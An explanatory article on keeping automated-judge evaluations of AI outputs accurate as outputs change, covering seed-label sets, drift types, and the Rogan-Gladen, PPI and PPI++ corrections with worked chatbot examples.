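# Keeping evaluation labels accurate as AI outputs change: human seed labels and automated judges

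## How evaluation labels go out of date

Developers of AI systems need to know how good their systems' outputs are, but many outputs, such as a chatbot's replies to customers, have no answer key, and their quality is a matter of readers' judgement. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many evaluators give most of the work to a judge, an automated grader that is usually a language model prompted or fine-tuned for the task. People still label a small share of the outputs. Evaluators use this seed set, which many papers call the calibration set, to measure, correct or train the judge.

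Evaluation labels go out of date because they stay fixed while the outputs change. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that human labels cost money, so evaluators collect them in advance, while new outputs keep arriving in batches that may differ in quality. Older research on data streams calls the extreme case, in which labels exist only at the start, the "initially labelled" setting. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, note that nobody can confidently verify a model's accuracy in this setting once the labels stop. Even so, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's labels as ground truth or apply rough fixes, such as pooling the verdicts from several prompts.

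### One month of chatbot answers

In a hypothetical example, a shop runs a customer-service chatbot that produces 10,000 answers a month. These answers form a stream, meaning outputs that arrive over time and need labels. People label 200 randomly chosen answers as pass or fail, and an automated judge labels the other 9,800.

The true label of an answer is the one the chosen human procedure would give it under the stated criteria. This definition requires the procedure to give only one label. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree, or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements. How far real labellers meet that assumption is a separate question.

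The judge also scores the 200 seed answers, which allows a comparison:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass (good answers) | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| People fail (bad answers) | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Because the seed set has only 50 bad outputs, the specificity estimate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 0.60 for this judge. A J of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and a J of 1 means it makes no mistakes. If J is negative, reversing every label would make the judge better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) credits the statistic to Peirce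 in 1884 and Youden in 1950.

### A right rate with wrong labels

The shop might want a correct label on each answer, so that staff can write to every customer who received a bad one, or a correct overall rate, so that a manager knows what share of answers was good. Researchers who estimate such rates call the task quantification, and they have long stressed that it differs from labelling. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, explains that the quality of the labels depends on the total number of wrong passes and wrong fails, whereas the quality of the rate depends on the difference between the two numbers.

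In the chatbot case the gap is zero. If the seed-set error rates and the share of good answers hold for the other 9,800 answers, the judge wrongly fails 735 good answers and wrongly passes 735 bad ones. These errors cancel out, so the reported pass rate of 75% is correct even though 1,470 labels are wrong. That rate is all the manager needs, but the staff writing to customers need correct labels for individual answers.

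The agreement is also a coincidence. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an imperfect classifier counts exactly the right number of positive cases, and warns that the match holds only under specific conditions. Lee and colleagues plot the raw pass rate of a judge with the same 90% and 70% rates. It is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when the true pass rate is above 75%.

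The choice of judge also depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare pass rates or label individual responses correctly. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the measured difference between two pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. In the chatbot case, a true fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of 6. They therefore recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks judges identically. One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses; Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49, so it is the better choice for comparing violation rates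 across models. But A makes 153 errors and B makes 105, so B is the better choice for an evaluator who wants correct individual labels and minds both kinds of error equally, as long as violations stay that rare.

### What can change

Researchers use inconsistent names for changes in a stream. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists at least seven different terms for just one kind of change. "Concept drift" is the most confusing term because many papers, including *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), use it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. A narrower usage distinguishes the kinds of change.

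**Covariate shift** means that the mix of outputs changes while the right label for any given output stays the same. Suppose a third of a chatbot's answers normally concern refunds, but two thirds do after a big sale. People would pass 75% of both refund answers and other answers. The judge catches 50% of bad answers about refunds and 80% of bad answers on other subjects. Its overall specificity therefore drops from 70% to 60%, even though the judge and the standard haven't changed.

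**Prevalence shift**, or label shift, means that the share of good outputs changes while the outputs within each class look as they did before. Suppose the chatbot's document search breaks and its familiar kinds of wrong answer become twice as common, so that half of all answers are bad. Sensitivity and specificity don't change, because each describes only one class. Collot and colleagues prefer them to other measures for this reason. But an answer that the judge passes is now less likely to be good. In the seed set, 90% of passed answers were good, compared with only 75% after the search broke.

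**Concept drift**, in the narrower sense, means that the right label for a given kind of output changes. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the 1,000 answers a month that give the period as 30 days become wrong. A judge whose instructions still mention 30 days continues to pass nine in ten of them. The seed labels on such answers are now wrong too, so checking the judge against the old seed set would not reveal these mistakes. The same happens when the human labellers change what they are willing to accept.

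These three terms describe what changes in the data, and two more describe where the change comes from. **System drift** is a change in the quality of the AI system under evaluation. The broken search is an example, which shows that one event can have a name from each group. **Judge drift** is a change in how the judge scores the same output. Suppose the company that supplies the judge updates its model without notice, and the new version is stricter, passing 75% of the good answers and failing 85% of the bad ones.

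A newer judge is not reliably better than the one it replaces, or even different in a predictable way. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets. The only robust gain between neighbouring models came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No MiniMax release was a robust improvement on the one before it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), based on 14,882 judge calls, adds that a new judge can rank outputs differently, in which case no single adjustment to its scores recovers the old ones.

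Judges are noisy, so a single changed verdict doesn't show that a judge has drifted. In one test setting in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Showing drift requires a change across many items that is larger than the change seen when an unchanged judge scores the same items twice.

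### An unchanged judge and unfamiliar answers

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. Suppose the shop moves its chatbot to a newer language model that writes longer, smoother and better formatted answers. The new model gets 30% of its answers wrong instead of 25%, and the wrong ones are harder to spot, so the judge now catches only half of them. Formally, this is a covariate shift rather than judge drift. The judge would still give any old answer its old score, so re-scoring a fixed set of old answers would show no change. In the refund example, the seed set contained some refund answers, from which an evaluator could have learned how well the judge scores them, but it contains no answers from the new model.

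*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a model's response to a hostile prompt is harmful, and found that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's. One judge, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, had accuracies as low as 45% on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and as high as 58% on outputs from a Gemma model when the harmful request was put directly. Hostile prompts are a hard setting, and the gaps may be smaller for a shop's chatbot. Still, the result counts against Lee and colleagues' assumption that a judge's error rates are the same on old and new data because evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both, since those rates can change on text from a different model.

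The figures below put the invented examples side by side, per 10,000 answers.

| What happens | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of the seed set | 75% | 75% | 1,500 |
| Refund questions double | 75% | 77.5% | 1,750 |
| Document search breaks | 50% | 60% | 2,000 |
| Refund period shortens | 65% | 75% | 2,300 |
| Supplier makes the judge stricter | 75% | 60% | 2,250 |
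| New chatbot model writes smoother answers | 70% | 78% | 2,200 |

The broken search and the stricter judge both give a reported rate of 60% and a J of 0.60, so a team cannot tell from either number whether the shop has a serious fault, as in the first case, or its chatbot is as good as ever, as in the second. According to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a team that guesses wrong may roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real decline as a quirk of the judge.

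The smoother answers are arguably worse, because nothing signals a problem. The reported rate rises by three points while the true rate falls by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found the same kind of reversal in simulation, even after correction. When two models shared one seed set, the comparison could confidently show a negative difference when the true difference was positive.

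### How often the source of outputs changes

New models arrive often enough to make this a routine problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and has measured how long each top-scoring model kept the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of those later leads, at 98 days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the count on 8 July.

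Some of these changes are small. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even where the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it recalculates old scores as benchmarks are added. But Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026.

Few companies replace their chatbot every time a new model takes the lead, so replacing it every seven weeks is closer to the fastest plausible pace than to a typical one. At that pace, a seed set that people labelled a year ago would contain answers from a chatbot that has since been replaced about seven times. Automated judges are chosen from the same pool of models, so their owners have the same reasons to replace them.

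### Evidence about keeping labels accurate

Four kinds of evidence bear on what an evaluator can do about outdated labels, and they support different kinds of conclusions. Mathematical results show what follows from given assumptions. For example, they can show that a corrected pass rate stays right when prevalence changes but the judge's error rates do not, or that errors stay bounded when a judge learns from pseudo-labels, which are model-made labels treated as true. They cannot show whether those assumptions hold for a particular chatbot.

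In controlled experiments, researchers have the true labels and often introduce the change themselves, so they can measure how far accuracy falls and how soon a detector flags the change. Their results apply to real changes only to the extent that the staged change resembles them. Studies of human labellers test whether people would give the same output the same label a month later, which the other work mostly assumes. Reports from evaluation systems in use can show which changes occur in practice and what resources are needed to handle them. These reports are weakest on the errors that matter most here, the undetected ones, because an operator can't count them without fresh human labels.

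## Estimating a pass rate from judge labels and a seed set

In a stable stream, the seed set is a random sample of the same outputs that the judge labels, and neither the judge nor the human standard changes. An evaluator can then use the seed labels to correct the overall pass rate for the judge's errors. Several formulas do this. In large samples they all centre on the true rate, but they differ a good deal in precision.

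Suppose the shop's judge still passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, but the true pass rate is now 80% instead of 75%. The judge labels 10,000 answers, and people label a separate random sample of 200, which the judge also scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the seed set match the true rates exactly:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 144 | 16 | 160 |
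| People fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

### Inverting the judge's error rates

Write θ for the true pass rate, q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. A share θ of the outputs is good, and the judge passes q₁ of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is bad, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − q₀ of those. Its expected pass rate p is the sum:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

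In the example this is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.78, two points below the true pass rate of 80%. Collecting more judge labels does not correct this error. With 10,000 labels, the usual 95% interval around 78% extends only 0.8 points either way, so it excludes 80%.

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), a straight line whose slope is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

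θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here the estimate is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, which is the true pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula fails when J is zero, because the pass rate from the judge's labels is then the same whatever the true rate is.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate p from the judged outputs and q₀ and q₁ from the seed set, and each estimate adds uncertainty. With n judged outputs, m₁ good seed outputs and m₀ bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the large-sample variance of the corrected rate as

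[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

The three terms in the example are 0.000017, 0.00021 and 0.00036. They add up to 0.000587, and dividing by J² = 0.36 gives 0.00163. The square root is 0.040, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 7.9 percentage points.

About 97% of this variance comes from the 200 seed outputs. If the evaluator knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the margin would be 1.4 points. Dividing by J² inflates the variance when the judge is weak. A J of 0.6 multiplies it by 2.8, and a J of 0.2 would multiply it by 25.

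The plain formula is unreliable when counts are small, so Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of the two seed-set rates, add about two of each to the counts behind the judge's pass rate, and shift the interval's centre slightly. For the shop, the adjusted interval runs from 71.8% to 88.0%, almost the same as the plain one.

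### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the sensitivity and specificity at all. The evaluator measures how far the judge's pass rate on the seed set is from the human one, and subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the stream:

PPI estimate = judge's rate on the stream − (judge's rate on the seed set − human rate on the seed set)

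On the shop's seed set, the judge passes 78% of outputs and people pass 80%. The judge's average error is therefore −2 points, so the estimated pass rate is 78 + 2 = 80%.

The variance of the PPI estimate is p(1 − p)/n plus the variance of the individual errors divided by the number of seed labels, m. An error is +1 when the judge wrongly passes an answer, −1 when it wrongly fails one and 0 otherwise. The judge errs on 28 of the 200 answers, or 14%, and the variance of the errors is 0.1396. The resulting margin of error is 5.2 points. Human labels alone, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per label, give a margin of 5.5 points. PPI therefore reduces the margin only slightly here, and if the judge made noticeably more mistakes, PPI would give a wider margin than the human labels alone.

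PPI++ prevents that by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = human rate on the seed set + λ × (judge's rate on the stream − judge's rate on the seed set)

A weight of 0 gives human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives PPI. The bracket measures the chance difference between the judge's pass rates on the stream and on the seed set. If the judge passes a smaller share of answers in the seed set, the seed set probably contains a smaller share of good answers than the stream, so the human pass rate is probably too low and the evaluator should raise it. How much to raise it depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. Since both samples come from the same stream, the bracket averages zero over repeated draws, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

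The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge labels, divided by (1 + m/n) times the variance of the judge's labels. For the shop the covariance is θ(1 − θ)J = 0.096 and the judge's variance is 0.1716, so λ is about 0.55. With that weight the variance of the estimate is

θ(1 − θ)/m × [ 1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n) ]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. The part outside the bracket is the variance from human labels alone. The bracket cannot exceed 1, because ρ² cannot be negative, so PPI++ with the best weight never does worse than human labels alone. If the judge is useless, ρ and λ are both zero and the evaluator is left with the human estimate. In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the seed set too, so this is a guarantee for large samples only.

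In the example, ρ² is 0.336 and the margin is 4.5 points. To get the same margin without a judge, the shop would need 298 human labels instead of 200.

### Why Rogan-Gladen comes last

All four estimates of the shop's pass rate are 80%, with these margins:

| Method | 95% margin | Human labels giving the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.9 points | 98 |
| Human labels alone | 5.5 points | 200 |
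| PPI | 5.2 points | 224 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 4.5 points | 298 |

An evaluator with 10,000 extra judge labels gets a less precise estimate here than one who discards them, because the Rogan-Gladen correction uses the seed labels only to measure how the judge errs. It does not use the direct evidence that people passed 160 of the 200 answers.

PPI++ uses both kinds of evidence, so its figure in the last column is the sum 98 + 200 = 298. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the lowest variance that any well-behaved large-sample method can reach with pass/fail labels, and show that optimally weighted PPI++ reaches it. Rearranging their formula shows that this minimum is the variance of the precision-weighted average of the human-only and Rogan-Gladen estimates, which is why the two figures add. They also prove that PPI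 has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance.

Two unlucky seed sets show the difference. Suppose the sample contains 150 good answers instead of 160, while the judge's error rates are exactly right. Human labels alone now give 75% and PPI++ about 77%, but Rogan-Gladen still gives 80%, because it does not depend on the share of good answers in the seed set. Now suppose the sample has the right 160 good answers, but the judge passes 16 of the 40 bad ones instead of 12. Human labels alone still give 80% and PPI++ gives 79%, but those four extra passes lower Rogan-Gladen by four points, to 76%. Both kinds of bad luck are ordinary, and in each case PPI++ falls between the other two estimates.

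### How much human labelling a judge can save

As the number of judged outputs grows, the gain from PPI++ approaches 1/(1 − ρ²). For the shop that limit is 1.51, so even unlimited judge labels would raise the effective sample size of its 200 human labels only from 298 to 301. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method can exceed this limit if it uses only the human and judge labels and not the content of the outputs.

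Their main result quantifies this ceiling. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most one half. Adding the judge's labels then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. This limit holds even when agreement is high. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, a judge that passed every answer would agree with people on 95% of them but would not help estimate the pass rate.

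The condition matters because it describes the frontier, where a new model may well be better than the model judging it. Dorner and colleagues limit this claim to tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a judge may agree with people more often than the model is right, in which case the theorem no longer applies. The shop's judge agrees with people on 86% of answers and the chatbot is right on 80%, so the theorem doesn't apply there. The gain is still only 1.5, which shows that a judge can fall outside the condition without doubling the value of the human labels. If the chatbot improved to 90% and the judge kept the same error rates, agreement would be 88%, the bound would apply, and the gain would shrink to about 1.3.

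Dorner and colleagues also measured the gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. They found that using a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone, and their condition is the same threshold, ρ² above one half. In the table, PPI++ is worth the 200 human labels plus whatever Rogan-Gladen is worth, so Rogan-Gladen is worth more than 200 exactly when PPI++ is worth more than 400. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are good, and about 89% when 80% are good. The shop's judge, at 90% and 70%, would not meet this condition at any true pass rate.

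Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on the map using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The seven included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. None of them crossed the boundary either, though the stronger judges came closer. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, one of four judges, GPT-4.1-mini, did cross it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. GPT-4.1-mini had not crossed it on Chatbot Arena, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

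On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges could have doubled the value of the human labels, but an evaluator using PPI++ would still gain something from any judge whose labels correlate with the human ones. Some of the disagreement between judges and voters may also come from the voters' tastes, which no judge can fully predict.

### Simulations and benchmark tests

The formulas rest on large-sample approximations, so the intervals may not contain the true rate as often as they should. Lee and colleagues checked this by simulating a judge with the same 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity as the shop's, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 seed labels. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates from 0 to 100%. Their adjusted 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every pass rate. The interval around the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained it, except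 at a few pass rates where the judge's errors roughly cancelled.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate the win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, 10% of the human-labelled pairs served as the seed set. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, depending on the model. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate the top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, whose true win rates were 85% and 79%.

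This imprecision can even make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues counted how often the estimated order of all six models was exactly right:

| Judge and share of pairs in the seed set | Raw judge labels | After Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw labels already ranked the models well, so the correction mostly added noise when the seed set was small, though it helped with four times as many human labels. An evaluator can't tell from a judge's agreement rate whether its raw labels will rank models this well. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can still be wrong about a model's score by up to 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, its raw labels reliably order only models whose true scores differ by more than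 20 points.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of 2,000 outputs, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels on average and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. Every corrected method had roughly the right coverage, but Rogan-Gladen intervals tended to be wider than necessary when there were few labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. With the weakest judge, at 60% on both measures, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The division by J² causes this, because J is only 0.2 for that judge.

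### Small seed sets

The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than human labels alone is least reliable when labels are scarce, because a poorly estimated weight adds noise. The real data in Chen and colleagues' paper suggest that this matters. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena, using two judges and only 41 to 49 human labels each time. At 90% confidence, PPI++ gave the narrowest intervals, at 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. But the textbook formula for that many human labels alone gives an interval at most about 26 points wide, so the judges do not seem to have added any precision.

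*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) addresses this problem with evalstats, a Python package for small evaluations. The package pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable target and accounts for the uncertainty in that weight. It does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo based this minimum only loosely on simulations, so reaching it does not mean the method is safe.

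Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Under Dorner and colleagues' ceiling, those values allow maximum gains of 1.67 and 1.25. The shop's judge falls between them, with a ρ² of 0.336. By this rule, its benefit, equivalent to 98 extra labels, is marginal, though the judge may be cheap to run.

The package also covers comparisons between systems, where Arawjo finds that running significance tests on raw judge scores is a more serious danger. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives are most likely when the judge's agreement with humans is "almost perfect", which is when researchers feel safest skipping the correction. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a difference that looked highly significant but was entirely false, even though the imagined researchers had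 combined several judges and validated them on held-out data. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

PPI++ can still help with few labels if the judge is good enough. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) tested it on ESCI, a benchmark of shopping searches, by estimating what share of the top four results was relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 48 queries, 1.6 times as many.

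Divekar ran the judge on 60,000 queries for $946, but 3,000 gave nearly the same standard error and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query. The number of judged outputs affects the variance only through 1 + m/n, which is already down to 1.01 at 100 judged outputs per human label. Beyond that point, gaining precision requires more human labels or a better judge.

### Deciding whether a system meets a threshold

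Sometimes an evaluator needs to decide whether a chatbot's rate of bad answers is below a limit, such as 25%, rather than estimate the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for this from the judge's error rates. The test first converts the limit on bad answers into a limit on answers that the judge fails. The shop's judge fails 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, so if exactly 25% of answers were bad, it would fail 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 25% of all answers. The test then lowers the limit on failed answers to allow for uncertainty, including in the error rates.

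With the shop's 200 seed labels and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a bad system, the limit drops to 20.8%. The judge fails 22% of answers, so the chatbot does not qualify, even though its true failure rate is 20%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit would be 24.3% and the chatbot would qualify. Feng and colleagues call this difference in performance the oracle gap, and in their comparison it affected every practical method, including PPI.

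They acknowledge that PPI has more power to approve a good system. This holds for the shop, where a one-sided 95% bound from PPI++ puts the failure rate below 23.8%, which is low enough to approve the chatbot. In exchange, they get a separate estimate of each kind of error, which helps an evaluator choose a judge and decide how many labels to buy. Lee and colleagues also accept the wider Rogan-Gladen interval, but they do so because the correction remains valid under prevalence shift.

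## Theory of correction when the outputs no longer match the seed set

The Rogan-Gladen correction gave the widest interval in a stable stream, but when the share of good answers changes, it can be the only method that estimates that share correctly. Suppose the shop labels its 200 seed answers in month one, when 80% of answers are good, and keeps using those labels. In month two the chatbot's document search breaks, and only 60% of answers are good. The judge still passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, so it passes 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 66% of the new answers.

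Rogan-Gladen recovers the true rate from the judge's 66% pass rate in month two: (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 60%. PPI gives 68%, because it adds the two percentage points by which the judge's pass rate fell below the human pass rate in month one. Conditional calibration uses the share of good answers among those the judge passed and among those it failed. In the seed set, these shares were 92% (144 of 156) and 36% (16 of 44), so the estimate for month two is 0.66 × 0.923 + 0.34 × 0.364 = 73%.

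### What each method assumes

Each method applies a quantity measured on the seed set to the stream, and its estimate is right only if that quantity hasn't changed. PPI uses the judge's average error, which has risen from −2 to +6 points because there are now more bad answers for the judge to pass wrongly and fewer good ones for it to fail wrongly. Conditional calibration uses the share of good answers among those the judge passed, which has fallen from 92% to 82%, and among those it failed, which has fallen from 36% to 18%. Only the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

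The last column of the table adds a second change, in which the judge also catches fewer bad answers.

| Method | What has to hold | Only quality falls | Specificity also falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | Wrong passes equal wrong fails in the stream | 66% | 74% |
| Seed labels alone | Same true pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| PPI | Same average judge error | 68% | 76% |
| Conditional calibration | Same share of good answers behind each verdict | 73% | 78% |
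| Rogan-Gladen | Same sensitivity and specificity | 60% | 73% |
| True pass rate | | 60% | 60% |

PPI++ with its best weight also gives 73% when only quality falls, which is worse than plain PPI. Each seed-based estimate in the table equals the human pass rate on the seed set plus a weight λ times the change in the judge's pass rate. A true fall of 20 points lowers the judge's pass rate by 20 × J = 12 points, so an estimate captures a share λJ of the fall. Seed labels alone have a weight of 0 and capture none of it, PPI has a weight of 1 and captures 60%, and Rogan-Gladen has a weight of 1/J and captures all of it. The weight that makes PPI++ most precise in a stable stream is about ρ²/J, so it captures only a share ρ² of the fall, about a third for this judge. PPI++ gets its precision from the seed set's pass rate, which is now out of date.

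Lee and colleagues, who set out these assumptions, tested them by simulating a judge with the same error rates on 1,000 outputs, half of them good, with 200 seed labels. They varied the share of good outputs in the seed set from 25% to 75% and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Rogan-Gladen was unbiased at every share. Seed labels alone, PPI and conditional calibration were biased whenever the seed set's share differed from the stream's. For a seed set that is 75% good, the bias calculated from the formulas above is 10 points for PPI, 16 for conditional calibration and 25 for seed labels alone.

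The simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, so the result confirms the algebra but cannot show that real judges keep the same rates across sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, response style or prompt type could change the error rates.

If the error rates stay the same, the seed set need not resemble the stream, so an evaluator can include more bad answers. The shop's Rogan-Gladen margin in month two is 10.7 points, largely because only 40 seed answers are bad. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and using it to choose the split between bad and good answers. Under their formula, the seed set would have about 94 bad answers and 106 good ones, which would reduce the margin to 8.6 points. But if a fifth of answers are bad, as in month one, people would have to label about 470 random answers to find 94 bad ones.

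### One judge rate, two possible truths

A judge's pass rate of 66% is also possible when 73% of answers are good. This would happen if the search works and customers have started asking different questions, but 92% of passed answers and 36% of failed ones are still good. Conditional calibration would then give the correct estimate, and Rogan-Gladen's would be 13 points too low. The judge's labels are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs to know what changed to choose the right method.

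Rogan-Gladen suits a fault that makes familiar mistakes more common. When the mix of questions changes, every method's assumption may fail. In the earlier refund example, doubling the share of refund questions left the true pass rate at 75% but raised the judge's pass rate to 77.5%. With the original seed set, PPI would estimate 77.5% and Rogan-Gladen 79.2%. Although Rogan-Gladen tolerates prevalence shift, its estimate here is further from the true rate than the judge's uncorrected rate.

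As one remedy, Lee and colleagues propose estimating the error rates separately for groups of outputs, such as short and long responses, and correcting each group before combining them. This would give the right rate in the refund example, but with less precision. Of the 200 seed answers, about 67 would concern refunds and only about 17 of those would be bad, so the judge's specificity on refunds would be uncertain by 24 percentage points either way. Grouping cannot help with a kind of answer that is missing from the seed set.

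### When the judge misses more of the new mistakes

Suppose that month two's bad answers are also harder to spot, so that specificity falls to 50%. Researchers have measured such losses when judges grade another model's outputs. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 74% of answers, and every correction based on the old seed set is wrong by at least 13 points. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is 73%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 82% that excludes the true rate of 60%, so a serious fall in quality looks mild.

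New human labels solve this problem. Suppose people label a new random sample of 200 month-two answers and pass 60% of them, while the judge passes 74%. The average judge error is now 14 points, and PPI gives 74 − 14 = 60%. PPI is unbiased whatever caused the change, because the seed set is again a random sample of the stream the judge is labelling. This holds even if the human standard has changed, since the new labels reflect the new standard.

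The evaluator should not simply pool the new labels with the old ones. With 200 of each, the average judge error would be 6 points, and PPI would again give 68%.

Rogan-Gladen is also correct with the fresh labels, but its margin is 13.8 points. PPI's margin is 6.8 points, the same as for human labels alone, and PPI++'s is 6.1. Fresh labels remove the bias but don't make the weaker judge more informative.

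### Why a weak judge magnifies the error

A company that replaces its chatbot may want to reuse the labels from the old model instead of paying for new ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, examines what happens if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Let Δq₁ and Δq₀ be the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the seed set to the new model, and θ the new model's true pass rate. The error in the Rogan-Gladen estimate is then

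[ θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀ ] / J

with J measured on the seed set. The part in brackets is the effect of the changed error rates on the judge's pass rate. In month two it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 points, and dividing by 0.6 turns it into 13. If J were 0.2, the same 8 points would become 40.

Dividing by J is unavoidable when the seed labels come from another model. The judge's labels shrink every true difference to J times its size, so a method that recovers the difference from them has to divide by J, which also enlarges any error. Fiedler shows that this applies to PPI++ too, because with such seed labels it is unbiased only when its weight is 1/J, and that weight makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. When the seed labels come from the model under test, PPI++ avoids the problem because it can give a weak judge little weight.

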